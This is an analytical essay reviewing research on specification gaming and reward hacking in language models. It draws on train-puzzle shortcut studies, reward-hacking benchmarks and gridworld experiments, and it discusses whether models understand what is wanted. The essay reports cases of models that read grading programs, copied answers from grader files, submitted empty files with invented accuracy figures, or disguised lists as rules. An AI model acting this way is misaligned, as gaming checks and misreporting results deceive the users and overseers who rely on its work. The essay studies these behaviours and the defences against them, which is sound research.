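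The researchers used 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. In each puzzle, the model receives a description of some trains and their cars, along with the direction each train goes, east or west. Its instructions are to find a rule that captures the underlying pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". But an ordinary checker tests only whether the rule gives every train in the puzzle the right direction, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains (train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east) passes without containing any pattern.

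To catch such answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and left their colours and other properties alone. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming. A list of names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed after the renaming. Some results were:

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
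|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary checker would have counted about 77% of the hardest puzzles as solved by GPT-5 nano, when the model had really solved 3%. Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles, where finding the rule takes little work. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts but also found many more real solutions.

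Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, because the eight models they class as trained without such rewards took none. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts, and two of the six models trained with verifiable rewards, both versions of Olmo 3, took none. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 is more useful because, according to the paper, Olmo 3.1 had the same kind of training for longer, and only Olmo 3.1 took shortcuts.

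The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which the researchers trained two copies of a smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, changing only the checker. One copy earned its reward from the ordinary checker and the other from the check with renamed trains. For about 250 training steps, the first copy did equally well on both checks. Then its reward from the ordinary checker kept rising while its result on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap throughout. This shows that a lenient checker can cause the behaviour and a stricter one can prevent it, at least for one small model on one kind of puzzle.

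The way training compares rewards can also make such a habit hard to lose. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a correct answer requires a series of replacements, but the checker looks only at the last pair. Correct answers always pass, but so do answers that get only that pair right. The training method generates a group of answers to each task and shifts the model towards those with more reward than the rest. If every answer in a group passes, the group has no effect on the model. Training therefore does not move a model that games the checker every time back towards correct answers.

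Some of the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues found were plain lists. Others were phrased as a rule, such as that a train goes east if it has this car, or that one, and so on through the eastbound trains. The researchers suspect that training encourages models to hide what they are doing. But their test uses only the final answers, so it cannot show whether a model had worked out that a list was not the kind of answer required.

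## Does the principle hold for language models that can say what was wanted?

In a Scientific American interview about chatbots some years after the book, Shane still described a mismatch between the intended problem and the specified one. She said people ask chatbots for correct information, but training teaches the models "to sound correct" and does not firmly tie their answers to real-world accuracy. She thought the algorithms still made the same kinds of mistakes as at the beginning, and she advised against using them wherever a correct answer matters.

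Her example was a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. The last known case predated the internet, so hardly any pictures of spotless giraffes existed online. Image-labelling programs described this giraffe's coat as spotted anyway. Shane concluded that such a program is "not really looking at the spots" and lacks deeper understanding. But the sheep on grass suggest a simpler explanation. If practically every giraffe in the training pictures has spots, a program that mentions spots whenever it detects a giraffe loses almost nothing on its score.

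Her description of training is now incomplete, because part of training rewards accuracy through reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, at least in mathematics and programming. It is harder to build a checker for the interviewer's example of whether something is poisonous to dogs.

### After the worm

The worm comparison has held up less well. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of these problems within a few months. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of them.

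In mathematics, though, the problem as stated is unusually close to the problem intended, because a precise conjecture settles what would count as a proof. A system could be superhuman at proving theorems and still be poor at working out what somebody wants from a vague request.

The more direct objection to Shane's principle is that language models can often say what people want. A current chatbot can explain why someone who asked for a sorting program would be unhappy with one that returns an empty list. The evolved program in that story could not represent the complaint. If a model can state the intention correctly and still games the task, it seems wrong to say that it "does not understand", at least on the strong reading, which is about whether the system can grasp what people mean.

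### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

People who worried about superintelligent machines distinguished understanding what someone wants from acting on it years before companies released chatbots built on large language models. They were answering the view that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be too clever to misread its instructions. A machine could understand its owner's wishes perfectly, as a con artist understands what his victims want, and still not act on them. It may predict which outcomes its owner would welcome, but it will bring them about only if something in it makes its choices depend on that prediction.

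Telling a machine to do what people mean helps only if it already acts on such instructions. Its makers have to make it do so before they can rely on its understanding. In machine learning, they would have to use examples and a score, either of which can define the wrong problem.

The argument was originally about machines whose goals programmers would write by hand, and it applies less neatly to language models. Companies train these models to follow instructions, and raters usually prefer answers that fit what the user meant. The same training therefore improves both the model's grasp of what people mean and its tendency to act on it. The argument establishes that a model can understand what people mean without acting on it, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

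### What models do when a loophole is available

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model records sales on the last day of a quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, but its emails also contain invalid ones, such as a sale that belongs to someone else. In another, the model has to complete several written tasks, and the file describing one of them is empty. Two settings use programming problems in which one of the tests requires a wrong output, so a correct program cannot pass them all.

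The researchers tested leading models from 2025, and every one gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers cite earlier reports of the same behaviour, including one by the evaluator METR that mainly concerned OpenAI's o3.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was supposed to summarise an article but found the file empty. It then read the grading program, which checked only whether each answer had the right format, and made up a summary in that format. This is hard to explain as a failure to see that the article was missing.

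Other settings are more ambiguous. In one, the model is told that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that picks this answer may have concluded that whoever set the question wants it. The researchers acknowledge that the correct behaviour may be unclear in some settings, but point out that at least one model rarely gamed most of them.

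In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could run commands and read files, and the jobs could be done honestly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The smallest differences deserve little weight. Thaman describes ten six-step instances of each kind of job per model, so a single exploit would be more than 1% of the steps, yet the paper lists rates as low as 0.3% for one kind of job.

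In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. It listed the files in its workspace, found one that the grader used internally, and copied the answers from it in two commands. The task description never mentioned the file. A person might well have thought it was fair to use, so the run doesn't show that the model acted against an intention it had recognised.

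In a run that is harder to excuse, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never loaded the classifier, and submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

Among the runs with an exploit where Thaman could read the model's reasoning, 72% included an explicit justification of this sort. Thaman suggests that many models treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If so, they have misjudged what is allowed, which is closer to misunderstanding than to knowing disregard. But a model can also justify an act that it could have recognised as unwanted, and the 72% could include both kinds of case.

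Thaman also tested harder versions of the jobs, which kept the same available exploits but required more honest work, so that a successful honest run took a median of 23 commands instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This looks like Shane's path of least resistance. If the models had only misread what they were allowed to do, adding honest work should not have raised the rate so much. But the harder jobs also included decoys and stricter requirements, which may have caused some extra misreading.

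### When a model has misread the task

Some failures that look like gaming are ordinary mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, into text that language models can play. In some games, the player receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. The prompts gave the models the grid and the possible moves but did not explain the aim.

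In Boat Race, the designers want the player to do laps of a circuit, and the visible reward comes from stepping onto arrow tiles along the way. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping onto one arrow tile and back off it, over and over. The researchers also tried telling one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its objective was to complete laps. The averages were:

| Model | Told to complete laps? | Visible reward | Hidden score |
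|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear prompts are not the main problem, because the Instruct model still did worse with the goal than the Thinking model did without it. But adding the goal closed more than half of the gap in hidden score between the two Qwen models, and the rest could be a difference in skill. Poor play explains these results at least as well as the exploitation of a flawed reward does. The Instruct model was not gaming successfully before it had the goal, since its visible reward was the lowest in the table, and even GPT-5-mini's loop earned less visible reward than honest laps did.

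Misunderstanding can also produce good behaviour. Another game tests whether the player resists being shut down, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score for not resisting. The researchers found from its reasoning that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, was shut down, and concluded that the item "must have been picked up". In a third game, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava but misjudged its own position and moved up into it.

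These are failures of understanding in Shane's original, strong sense, and they occurred in models that can fluently discuss the purpose of a safety test. A language model can evidently understand one task well and another poorly, so a single answer to whether "AI" understands will be wrong in some cases.

### What a correct answer afterwards proves

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that a model often acted in ways that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. Results like this are the usual evidence that a model understands what it should do but doesn't always do it.

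When a language model correctly says what was wanted, it shows that it can produce the information under some conditions, which is enough to rule out a total lack of understanding. It doesn't show that the information played any part in what the model did. Asking whether an action would harm someone puts harm into the text the model is working from, whereas the original task may have contained only a goal and some tools. People also fail to use what they know, as when somebody forgets a friend's allergy while cooking but can name it immediately if asked.

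Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, but Thaman notes that it may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and 28% of the exploits with visible reasoning came without an explicit justification. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models trained further to reason mentioned loopholes more often, such as ways to get a high score without knowing what the task was. They could not tell whether these models considered the loopholes more or only wrote about them more.

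Shane had GPT-3, an earlier language model, answer questions as if it were secretly a squirrel, and it described a squirrel's life convincingly. She meant this as a warning to people who believe a model is sentient because it says so. The same caution applies when a model says it knew an action was wrong, since it may be producing the answer that seems to fit the question.

The best test is to put the relevant knowledge into the task itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this by forbidding the exploit in each setting, for example by telling the model not to write special code for individual test cases. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started at a low rate. It dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but fell much less in the programming settings. If a model still writes special code after reading this instruction, the reason cannot be that nobody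 told it not to. It might have failed to connect the rule with its own program, or mistaken an incorrect test for a correct one and adjusted its solution in good faith, but these explanations are narrower than a general failure to understand what users want.

### The training process still understands nothing

A defender of Shane's principle can also apply it to the training process rather than the trained model, which is again the weak reading. Even if a model can explain why an answer is a cheat, training makes such answers more likely when the checker accepts them, because training depends only on the reward.

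Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning fit this reply. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models in which the second had received further training in reasoning, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. In every pair, the second model gamed more often than the first, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Thaman found a far larger difference between DeepSeek-V3, at 0.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 13.9%, which share their architecture and initial training.

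Neither comparison isolates rewarded cheating as the cause. Thaman's two models differ in all of their later training. In the other study, some of the first models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, and a model can't game a task it can't do at all. The researchers also could not say how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that training teaches.

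Çağatan and Zhao had more control because they trained small models directly on their games. Training raised the visible reward without improving the hidden score, so the gap between them widened. The researchers attributed this to the models' initial competence, which let them quickly find a strategy that earned some reward and settle on it before discovering a safer one.

Developers can use a model's understanding in training, as Anthropic did when Claude rewrote answers to fit its constitution. The adjustment step then works from better text, but it still cannot check whether the text expresses what anyone wanted. If the rewriting model makes a mistake, the model being trained will learn it.

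### Why the diagnosis matters

Clearer instructions help a system that has misread its task. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score by 31 points. In the setting with the empty file, telling models to skip any task they could not do reduced gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Perhaps many of the models had taken the request to complete all the tasks too literally.

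Success with an instruction does not prove that the system had misread the task, though. An employee who knows that padding expenses is against the rules may stop when reminded, even though he has learned nothing new. The drop in invalid sales could mean either that the model had misunderstood the task or that it only needed a reminder. Failure is more informative, because a model that breaks a rule it has just been given and can explain is unlikely to be corrected by more explanation alone.

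Stricter tests help in both cases, because they remove the reward for the exploit regardless of what the model understood. Thaman protected the files used for grading, restricted what models could read and verified each step of the work. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and models completed almost as many jobs correctly (82.8%, down from 83.2%). But people can close only the loopholes they have thought of, and Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models find subtler ones. Explicit bans have the same weakness. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could write precise bans because they had built the loopholes themselves, and they expect bans to work less well in real use, where nobody has a complete list of loopholes.
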